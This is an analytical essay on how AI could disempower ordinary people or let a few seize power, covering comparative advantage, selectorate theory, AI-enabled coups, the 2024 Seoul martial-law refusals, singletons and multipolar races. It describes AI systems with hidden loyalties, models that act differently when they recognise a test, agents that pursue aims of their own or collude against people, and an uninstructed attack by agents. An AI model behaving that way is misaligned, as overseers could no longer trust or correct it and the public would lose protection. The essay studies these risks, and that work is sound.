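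AI might weaken people's position more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the wells run dry. AI could do those jobs itself, and it does not run out. But AI could also make a society far richer than oil has made Norway, so a decent life for everyone might take only a very small share of its output. The history of oil cannot show which difference would matter more, because no oil state has been able to do without people entirely.

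### Whether work or property would protect people

Economists often reply that people will always have something to trade, because of the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can write 20 reports or answer 40 letters, while a person can write one report or answer four letters. The agent is faster at both, but in the time it takes to write one report it could answer only two letters, while the person could answer four. If the agent is busy, the two produce more in total when the person answers letters and leaves the reports to the agent.

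The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a living wage. The person answers a tenth as many letters as the agent. If the agent costs $1 an hour to run, an employer who cares only about letters will pay the person at most 10 cents an hour. If computing power is so scarce that the agent costs $500 an hour, the person could earn up to $50. Human wages would then depend on the price of machine time, which tends to fall as companies build more data centres.

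People might also prefer human teachers or nurses even when machines do the job better. Drago and Laine accept this but think it misses the point, because someone has to fund the school even if parents want a human teacher. The jobs would survive as long as people with money, or governments that answer to parents, were willing to pay for them.

A second reply is that people could live on what they own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that when wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are human. AI systems paid for their work would probably earn little, because anyone could run more copies of them, and governments could take more than half of their earnings. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, since their AI systems could invest for them. Davidson therefore sees no reason why humans as a whole should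 lose economic control unless the machines are misaligned.

This is a good answer to the claim that everyone will be disempowered, but it is much less reassuring for ordinary people. The poorer half of American households owns only about 2 or 3% of the country's household wealth. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people would own most of the capital, and he expects power to become heavily concentrated among them. He sees gradual disempowerment mainly as one way that could happen. A family without shares would be marginalised whether everyone lost power or a few owners kept it.

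Families with savings would be safer, though not entirely safe. Today someone who loses her savings can go back to work. If her labour were worth nothing, she could not earn them back, so she would depend much more on the courts and the state to protect her property. People who start out wealthy can also lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Most of the aristocrats stayed rich, however, which many people would consider an acceptable outcome.

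Taxes could spread the income more widely. Drago and Laine fear that competition would prevent this, since a country that taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income might fall behind one that let them reinvest all their earnings. The size of that risk depends on how much the tax would slow growth and whether the leading countries could agree on a common rate.

### Whether votes would be enough

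Pensioners seem to refute the whole argument. They would have no bargaining power in the strike example, because they produce nothing that employers would miss, yet rich democracies pay them large sums every year. Children and people too disabled to work also receive support. Something other than employers' need for labour protects these groups.

Pensioners receive support partly because other people still work. Workers pay for pensions because they have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and believe that pensioners have earned the money. A population that had never worked could not appeal to past contributions, and the owners who paid for its support would not expect to join it one day. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, so politicians fear them. The right to vote does not depend on being useful, so it could still protect people after their jobs had gone.

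Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, develop this reply using selectorate theory, from political science. To stay in office, a leader must keep a certain number of supporters happy. Suppose she has 1,000 units to spend. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them 100. If she needs a million, each would get only a thousandth of a unit, so she will win more support by paying for clean water or research that all of them can use at once. This reasoning applies whether or not the supporters have jobs.

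Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that they would lead to crisis. Wages rose instead, and democracies built welfare states that nobody could foresee in detail. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to find similar answers to AI. But factories still needed workers then, so people could strike as well as vote. We can therefore learn little from Marx's failed forecast about how democracies behave when people can only vote.

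The deeper worry is whether people could keep their votes. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the majority knows the promise will lapse once the threat of revolt has passed. Giving everyone the vote solves this problem because the majority can then set taxes itself, and taking the vote away later would require a coup or very broad agreement.

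If AI made revolt impossible, an elite would have no such reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, so governments would have more to fear from them. They also suggest that a ruler who relied on AI agents would have to bargain with them, since the agents might have their own goals and want a share of the wealth. Neither answer is very reassuring, because a world where many citizens can threaten mass destruction is itself dangerous, and agents that win concessions for themselves have no evident reason to share them with people.

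Their argument is stronger for countries that are already democratic. People there have the vote, so an elite does not have to be frightened into granting it. The masses become unnecessary only gradually, and the elite would have to break an existing constitution while courts, parties and voters were still in place. Masi and Ricciuti's finding about established democracies that discovered oil is also evidence for this.

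Voters would need to understand what they were voting on, and some people hope that personal AI representatives would help. A representative could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its owner how it would affect her. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help a little, but notes that states and corporations also pursue goals. They would have their own AI systems, and probably more of them. Even if a voter learned from her representative that a law harmed her, she would still need enough allies to change it.

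### Whether people would resist in time

Gradual disempowerment would take years, and people would presumably notice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks they treat technology as a force that advances by itself, and that they consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have also organised against new technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes refused them.

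Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He calls this disruption a "social singularity" and thinks it could split the future into many paths, some of which reverse the trend. This is a fair objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But it does not show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict could hurt ordinary people badly even if they won. Kulveit and colleagues think resistance might fail because companies that profit from replacing people could spend part of the profit on influencing law and opinion.

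Davidson finds it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose out. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn them of a ruinous competition, and that a few dozen people could agree to stop it because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. He guesses that a future in which well-aligned AI still leaves everyone disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That guess comes from rough notes written after a couple of days' work, so it deserves little weight.

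He also tried to construct the most plausible story against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People who hand over more decisions get ahead of their neighbours for a while. They come to see nothing wrong with letting the machines pursue some worthless aims of their own, and stop wanting AI that tells them otherwise. Those who object use AI less and own less of the economy each year, and humanity as a whole loses.

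Davidson thinks a slow process leaves time to respond, and that people will understand the problem better and have better tools once it is under way. He suggests putting off work on the problem. The strike example gives a reason to start earlier. At an 80% share, people can force those in charge to agree to a tax or a constitutional guarantee, but at 10% they can only ask. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends legislating in advance for much the same reason. An early law could protect people long after their strikes stop mattering, if courts and elections still work.

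Labour statistics show little sign that most people have lost their bargaining power yet. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers, but put employment in this young group 19% below that of its peers. Any effect would probably appear first among beginners, because a company that plans to automate a job can save money by not training newcomers. AI may not be the cause of the gap, since companies may have had other reasons to hire fewer young people for those jobs. Employment figures are also an imperfect measure of bargaining power. A company might keep all its staff and still stop worrying about a strike, because its AI agents could do most of the work during one.

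## How a few people could come to control the collective

Even the worst tyrants have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. When they do, a ruler can lose office within hours. If AI agents could do their work, a few people might take control of a superhuman collective, or use one to take control of a state, with far less help than any earlier ruler needed.

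### Why rulers have needed helpers

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, the French writer Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant whose only power is what they give him. His answer was that a chain of people profit from the tyranny. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred promote six thousand, who run the provinces and the finances. Further down, millions have some small stake. He didn't think guards explained it, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

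The same chain puts the tyrant at risk. La Boétie wrote that tyrants' closest favourites commonly killed them, because the favourites had seen how the tyrant treated others he claimed to love. He also thought the favourites lived worse than the peasants, because a peasant has done his duty once he obeys, but a favourite must guess what the tyrant wants before being told.

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished "power", which is what people can do when they act together, from "violence", which is what someone can do with weapons. She argued that governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, but that this helps them only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use the weapons. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the arms changed hands within a few hours. In 1968, Charles de Gaulle left Paris in the middle of a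 student revolt to see his generals and had to win their support with concessions. Arendt wrote that he would never have needed to make the trip if he could simply have given orders.

She thought only robot soldiers could change this. They would remove the human factor and might allow, in the words of her later book *On Violence*, "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

### The officers who refused in Seoul

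South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who obstructed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve flights over the capital, turned down the first request to let the troops' helicopters in at 22:46 because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. He refused three times in all, which delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to stop short of a bridge and wait.

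Military lawyers resisted too. When a commander wanted to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. One army corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order unlawful, though other corps sent theirs. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) adds that a brigade commander kept the live ammunition to himself and told his soldiers to avoid contact with civilians.

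The assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The officers deserve only part of the credit, because citizens and lawmakers had also barricaded the entrances, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Won praises the national police chief for not carrying out an order to arrest lawmakers, but he had also sent hundreds of officers to the assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him in December 2025 for sending them, according to the Associated Press (*South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025).

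Several of these people did nothing dramatic. Kim asked what a flight was for, which was part of his job. A plan that needs many people can fail because a few of them do slightly less than they were ordered to do.

### What changes when machines do the work

An AI agent in charge of the airspace over Seoul that night might have refused as Kim did, if its developers had trained it to ask for a lawful purpose. But automation moves the decision from dozens of officers to whoever chose the agent's training and instructions months earlier.

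The agents in an army might also all run on one model, which would change the odds that they all obey. Suppose a plan needs 20 officers, each of whom decides independently and is 90% likely to obey. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 50 officers, it is about half of 1%. Now suppose copies of one model fill all 20 posts, and there is a 90% chance that the model is of a kind that obeys such orders. The copies will tend to decide alike, so the plan has nearly a 90% chance of getting the obedience it needs. But if the model refuses, all the copies refuse and the plan fails.

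A plotter could also learn more beforehand about whether the agents would cooperate. Sounding out a colonel is dangerous because he may report the conversation, but a leader who controls an AI system can test it in made-up scenarios as often as he likes, although models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

Real officers don't decide independently, so the 12% is too low. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers in a coup mostly try to work out which side will win, because they don't want to fight one another. That makes early refusals important. Forty minutes of delay gave lawmakers time to reach the assembly, and other officers may also have taken it as a sign that the plan was in trouble.

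Roger Berkowitz's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) applies Arendt's remark to drones. Berkowitz points out that even a tyrant with drones needs people to build, program and maintain them. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves much more easily than soldiers who have to arrest or kill dissenters. Their refusal would also take longer to have an effect. Kim's refusal worked within minutes, whereas drones might fly for weeks after the mechanics walked out.

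### How a coup with AI could work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It warns of AI systems loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. A single plot could combine all three. Tom Davidson also discusses the danger in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

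An AI workforce loyal to one person could come about without anyone planning it. An army or ministry might replace people job by job because machines are cheaper or because a rival country is doing the same. Its suppliers would have to decide what the machines do when an order seems unlawful, and the simplest answer is to have them follow the chain of command, which ends with one person. Once machines hold enough of the posts, that person can have orders carried out that human staff would have refused. Soldiers in many countries have a legal duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, but software has no equivalent constraint unless someone builds it in.

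This route is most useful to people who already hold high office, as Yoon did. Political scientists call such an attempt a self-coup, in which a leader who already governs legally tries to escape the limits on his office. Yoon's attempt would have gone differently if AI agents that answered only to him had held the colonels' posts.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it seems to serve the institution that uses it but would serve someone else when it mattered. A parliament that would refuse to buy robots openly loyal to one man can't object to a loyalty it doesn't know about, so even people with no public office, such as the head of an AI company or an insider there, could use this route. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that such machines need not make up most of an army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out. They also worry that AI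 systems that help develop their successors could pass the loyalty on.

This is the most speculative part of their argument, because it assumes that a loyalty could survive testing and later retraining. A milder problem has already occurred. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had been trying to align itself with the company, and changed the model's instructions. Users found out quickly because they could see the searches. They would have no such warning of a loyalty that affected a model's behavior only during a political crisis.

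Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests they could ask it to plan political strategy, write propaganda or find gaps in a constitution's safeguards. They could also ask it to design new weapons. They might not break any law at first. A company normally finishes a model before selling it, and someone at the company decides who may use it and how much computing power they get. The danger grows if those people can use the model to extend their lead before others catch up.

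*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even when everyone follows the same path, a small lead becomes proportionally larger if the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose one group is a year ahead of another. If both double in size every year, the leader stays twice as large. But if the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about 1.2 times as large four years after it starts growing, twice as large after seven years, and nearly five times as large after seven years and nine months.

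No real group could follow that curve for long, since it reaches infinity after eight years. Computer factories and power stations take time to build, and rivals can copy ideas or hire people away. A leader may therefore have a large advantage for only a short time, so much depends on how quickly a coup could succeed.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes the argument about speed to its extreme. It warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could overturn any existing political or military authority and could be strong enough to ignore the usual checks and balances. That may be true if the system has no serious rivals and directly controls weapons, but with a weaker system, intelligence alone isn't enough to overcome physical resistance.

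### Whether such a ruler could stay in power

Most AI agents work on computers and can't physically occupy a parliament. They could help a plotter spread false orders or divide the army, but the plotter would still need armed people or armed machines, so the danger depends heavily on how far armies automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several groups that might turn an automated army to their own use, including foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, and politicians already in office. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to a foreign enemy because it could both disarm the army's owner and give the enemy control of the weapons.

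A group that seizes a country must still govern it. Arendt thought that violence could destroy power but never produce it. She wrote that an invading army immediately looks for local people to govern on its behalf, because occupation by force alone is so difficult. AI officials might replace those collaborators by collecting taxes and running the ports. But they would need to be good at nearly all the work of government, whereas a coup needs only enough force in a few places. There could therefore be a period when a small group could seize a state but couldn't run it without human help, and during that period mass refusal to cooperate would still work.

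*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states rely on loyalty to a nation, a party or a cause, which an AI agent can only simulate. Agents that act on their own could break the law or turn against the regime. Automation would also leave the regime with more and more citizens who have no work and little reason to support it.

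Simulated loyalty may be enough for a ruler, though. Many of the favourites la Boétie described were simulating it too, and the tyrant cared mainly about whether they did as he wished. It matters more whether a ruler can predict what his agents will do, which is the alignment problem. If he gets it wrong, he could end up handing the state to the machines, because he has already dismissed the people who might have stopped them. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and ordinary people would suffer whether he or the machines ended up in control.

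The disaffected citizens are a weaker threat than they may seem. Unemployed people can protest in large numbers, but Arendt herself wrote that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of England. The soldiers who faced the crowd in Seoul were mostly trying to avoid violence, and machines would show the same restraint only if someone had wanted them to.

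Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to a different step, the one from concentrated power to catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they don't think that concentrated power is enough to establish that AI would lead to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence. One also has to explain how the few would use their influence to do harm, and why nobody could correct it afterwards. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts a catastrophe, but a claim of domination needs less proof, because unchecked power over people is enough to make them unfree in Pettit's sense, even if the group later loses that power.

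### Why a smaller ruling coalition is worse for everyone else

A ruler who needs few helpers also has less reason to spend money on everyone else. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explained why in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which set out the selectorate theory that Goldstein and Salib used to defend the value of the vote. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is those members whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while a dictator may need only some generals and party officials.

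Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash or government contracts, or with public goods that benefit everybody. Suppose a country of 10 million people has $100 million to spend. A vaccination programme would cost all of it and be worth $50 to each resident, or $500 million in total. The leader could instead divide the money among supporters.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the vaccines to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
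|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 million | $50 | Cash |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $50 | Cash |
| 2 million | $50 | $50 | No difference |
| 5 million | $20 | $50 | Vaccines |

The vaccines are worth five times what they cost, yet a leader with 100,000 supporters does better by giving them cash. Even a leader who isn't cruel or corrupt by nature has this incentive, because if he chooses the vaccines, a rival can offer his supporters $1,000 each to replace him.

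Supporters also stay loyal because they are easy to replace. Suppose a coalition has 1,000 places and a million people could fill them. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may lose her place once he is settled, and if he picks his coalition at random, she has one chance in a thousand of getting it back. Because supporters fear losing their places, the current leader can keep more of the money for himself. This risk also helps explain why la Boétie's favourites kept serving a man they rightly feared.

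AI agents could shrink the coalition. A government that now depends on 100,000 officers, tax collectors and party workers might one day depend on the 50 people who control its agents. In the example, those 50 would get $2 million each and everyone else would get nothing from the budget. If the coalition shrank to the leader alone, he would not need to pay cronies. The theory then predicts little about how he would spend the money, because it explains spending by what a leader must do to stay in office. He might pay for the vaccines out of kindness and stop when he lost interest.

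The evidence for selectorate theory is mixed. Countries with large coalitions tend to provide more public goods, but most of them are also democracies with free newspapers and independent courts, so it's hard to tell whether coalition size makes the difference. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's data and found that few of its results held once they controlled for democracy as a whole. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied the same year with new tests, which they thought supported the theory. Oman's sultan is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, since he answered to very few people and still built a welfare state, probably because he feared revolt.

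### When obedience is the danger

A few people can rule through a superhuman collective only if it obeys them. The danger to ordinary people therefore depends on whether the collective obeys the people directing it and on how many of them there are.

| | A few people direct it | Many people direct it |
|---|---|---|
| The collective obeys | The few can decide matters for everyone else, who must hope that they mean well | The public decides, but minorities and outsiders must hope that the majority means well |
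| The collective does not obey | The few keep their titles but lose control, and face the same danger as everyone else | People go on voting, but their votes no longer change what the collective does |

Concentration of power belongs in the top left. AI-enabled coups lead there, and so would control of the collective by the elite that Vinge feared. The other combinations can also threaten people, so preventing a few people from ruling would not be enough to make a superhuman collective safe.

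*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. Power might gather in the "coding elite", sociologists' term for a loose group of programmers, technology executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms. More capable agents would extend this group's reach to work such as running businesses or setting economic policy. All humans might also lose power to the AI systems themselves. A government could hand its tax policy to an AI system in a single decision, or many organisations could each delegate a little, none seeing enough risk in its own share to stop.

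From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a few people control the collective or its agents are acting by themselves. A resident who loses her electricity, for example, may not know whether a director ordered it. Arendt's name for bureaucracy, "rule by Nobody", also fits the second case. She thought bureaucracy could be the most tyrannical government of all, because nobody is left to answer for what it does. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example of the second case, since OpenAI had not told its agents to carry it out.

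One party's loss of control need not be another's gain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can strengthen its own control at the people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control at the same time. In the bottom row, the directors would lose control along with everyone else and would share their interest in getting it back, whereas directors in the top left gain from keeping things as they are.

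An obedient collective is more dangerous when few people direct it, because fewer people have to want something harmful before it happens. Suppose someone proposes cutting off a rebellious city's medicine. If ten million voters direct the collective, millions of them must agree, and many will have friends or relatives in the city. With five directors, three votes may be enough, and an obedient collective will not hesitate the way Seoul's officers did. Ordinary people might be safer in that case if the collective sometimes ignored its directors.

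Whether a collective's disobedience protects people depends on why it disobeys. It might refuse to cut off the medicine because the order is illegal, or it might ignore an order to restore the supply in order to pursue an aim of its own. Both count as disobedience in the table, but only the first protects anyone. Even an agent that obeys only within legal limits is only as safe as the law, which a small group could change if it controlled parliament.

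Putting many people in charge has problems of its own. Arendt warned that a majority unrestrained by a constitution can suppress minorities very effectively without violence. Voters must also be able to follow what the collective is doing. Chan and colleagues note that understanding one decision by an AI system may not reveal the plan behind a long series of them. Voters who approve steps in a plan they can't see may have much less control than the number of votes suggests.

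### Who controls the strongest AI in late 2026

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claimed that five companies control the foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most other AI products depend. It attributed this concentration to the cost of computing power and argued that it would be almost impossible to reverse. Five is too low a count for all developers of capable models, since several Chinese companies now publish theirs for anyone to download, but it is closer to correct for the strongest models.

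Spending is even more concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this money goes into data centres, but some pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Because these companies rent computers to others, they don't decide how all of the machines are used, but they can decide whom to rent to.

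Access to the best models is uneven as well. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI keeps the full abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to restrict these abilities, since criminals would use them too, but the restriction also creates some of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. The risk is smaller if the testers work for many independent organisations that could notice and report abuse.

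Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how exclusive access to AI can become. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. This gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into how many months open-weight models are behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average, but that was before either of these models existed. These comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but have not released.

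Someone with a perfect copy of the best model would still be at a disadvantage to the company that made it. That person might be able to run one copy, or a few on rented machines, while Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at once in August. If power depends on how much work someone can do in the weeks before others respond, differences in computing power may matter more than differences in model quality. For now, the companies that own most of the computing power also depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers and many thousands of employees, any of whom could refuse to help.

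## Whether several rival collectives are safer than one

If a few people took control of a superhuman collective, other collectives might be strong enough to stop them. People who disliked how one collective treated them might be able to move to another. But rivals also race each other and sometimes fight, and they may profit more from fixing prices than from competing for customers.

### The case for several centres of power

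In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a Google research team, argue that superhuman intelligence will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, in combinations that change many times a day, rather than from a single giant mind. In their view, each earlier leap in intelligence also came from a new kind of group rather than a better brain. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing how they affected the wider economy.

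They find the same pattern inside individual AI models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between several points of view, and the researchers report that encouraging this debate makes the answers more accurate.

They conclude that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and that "power must check power". They want the AI systems of one institution to audit those of another. For example, a labour department's system could check whether a company's hiring algorithm discriminates, and a court's system could check whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude.

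The proposal is sensible, but the theory of intelligence does little to support it. DeepSeek-R1's internal debate takes place in one model, which one company can own. A superhuman collective could contain millions of disagreeing minds and still be controlled by a single board. Rival collectives will therefore check one another's power only if different people own or govern them.

The auditors also need to be independent and about as capable as the systems they audit. If the labour department and the company it audits use copies of the same model, the department may miss the mistakes it is supposed to find.

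### The case for one authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) considers the opposite arrangement, a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A superhuman collective would become a singleton if it outgrew all its rivals.

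The main attraction of a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they do not lead to war. If people set one up early enough, it could also stop a state or a small elite from using a technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources.

The main danger is that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation does. Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong:

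- Some of its people can emigrate.
- Better-run states can overtake it or intervene.
- Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it.
- The example of happier societies can inspire reform or revolution.

All of these require a place outside the failing state. He adds that surveillance and other security technologies could keep a singleton in place forever. A good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it, but unless its residents controlled it, that variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it.

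In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposes an arrangement between rule by a single power and unrestrained competition. He starts from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that people, unlike many other primates, band together against anyone who tries to dominate the group. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could do the same. Many of them, together with people who agree to be represented, would form an "AI Leviathan" that restrains dangerous AI systems and the people who misuse them. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a body to which individuals give up power in return for protection.

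The Leviathan works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose five collectives hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the world's computing power and weapons. The four smaller ones together hold 60%, so they can restrain the largest. But if the second-largest joins the largest, the other three have only 40%. And if the largest grows beyond 50%, the others cannot restrain it even if they all stay united, however many of them there are.

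Hendrycks warns that power is often very unequal and that AI systems that have learned to cooperate might collude against people, which would be catastrophic. He therefore thinks people must remain part of the Leviathan, but he finds it hard to say what they could offer the machines. He compares the relationship to that of corals and the algae inside them, which get shelter and give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make. But advanced AI systems might do better without people, so developers would have to make them depend on people artificially, and he expects competition to erode this dependence. He still thinks a group of AI systems with differing goals may well be less risky than a single powerful one.

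### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Rivals can hurt ordinary people even if none of them wants to. Suppose two collectives compete for contracts worth 100 a year in total. While people review the work of both, each wins half. If only one drops human review, it works faster and wins 80. But each collective that drops review also makes mistakes that do 40 of damage a year, for example by causing failures in a power grid that both use. This damage falls equally on the two. After subtracting it, they earn:

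| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 60 |
| A drops review | A earns 60, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns 10 more by dropping review, and B is in the same position. So both drop it and earn 10 each, although they could have earned 50 each by keeping it. Neither has miscalculated, and better-informed directors would make the same choice. Blackouts also hurt people outside the two collectives, but neither collective counts their losses.

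A court could change the result by making each collective pay for all the damage its mistakes cause. A collective that dropped review alone would then earn 40 instead of 50, and one that copied a rival would earn 10 instead of 20. But the court would have to be able to collect from a superhuman collective, which is a reason to want an authority above the rivals.

The two might also manage without a court, because they face each other every year. If A cheats, it gains 10 in the first year, but B can drop review in response, and A then earns 40 less in every later year. The threat works only if B can see whether A's human reviewers are really reviewing anything.

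Having more rivals makes the problem worse. With ten collectives sharing the grid, each would bear only a tenth of the damage from its own mistakes, so each would have more to gain from taking the risk. They would also find it harder to watch one another.

Hendrycks imagines military leaders who are certain they will lose a war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, because the enemy has already done so. They may do it despite believing it carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. If both sides take this risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%. With five such powers, it is 41%.

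### Harm without anyone to blame

The AI researcher Andrew Critch extends this kind of race to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" here means that there are several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his main story, the "production web", the failure happens in stages:

1. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that do not use it fall behind.
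2. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies run by people. Between them they supply materials, buildings, electricity and robots, so they no longer need to buy anything from outside the web.
3. Most of their workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has suffered harm.
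4. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. In one version, countries with strict rules relax them so as not to fall behind countries with looser ones.
5. People realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, but they now depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short.

Critch tells several versions of the story in which different actors play different roles. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The outcome is the same each time because the companies face the same competitive pressure. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep walking and she catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company in the web would achieve little,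 because its rivals would take over its business. He recommends both building AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalise people and reducing the competitive pressure itself.

The argument is weakest where it claims that companies would stop benefiting people. As Davidson argued about gradual disempowerment, human owners should keep control of the economy if their AI systems are well aligned. But company boards might be in the same position as the collectives in the example. Each board might tell its AI to consult it less often, because consultation slows the company down and other boards have already stopped requiring it. The AI would then make more and more decisions that the board would have rejected.

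That makes it plausible that owners could lose much of their control, but extinction would also require every board and government to fail to strike a bargain even as food ran out. People without shares would be in danger much sooner, because companies could price them out of food even while serving their owners perfectly.

It may also be hard to tell how many collectives there are. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a "patchwork" in which many limited agents together reach general intelligence that none of them has alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. People could be part of the patchwork too, even if they only do narrow tasks for agents that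 set the goals. Such a network might form gradually, without anyone noticing or deciding to build it. Five companies whose agents constantly trade with one another could therefore come to act as one collective while keeping separate names and boards.

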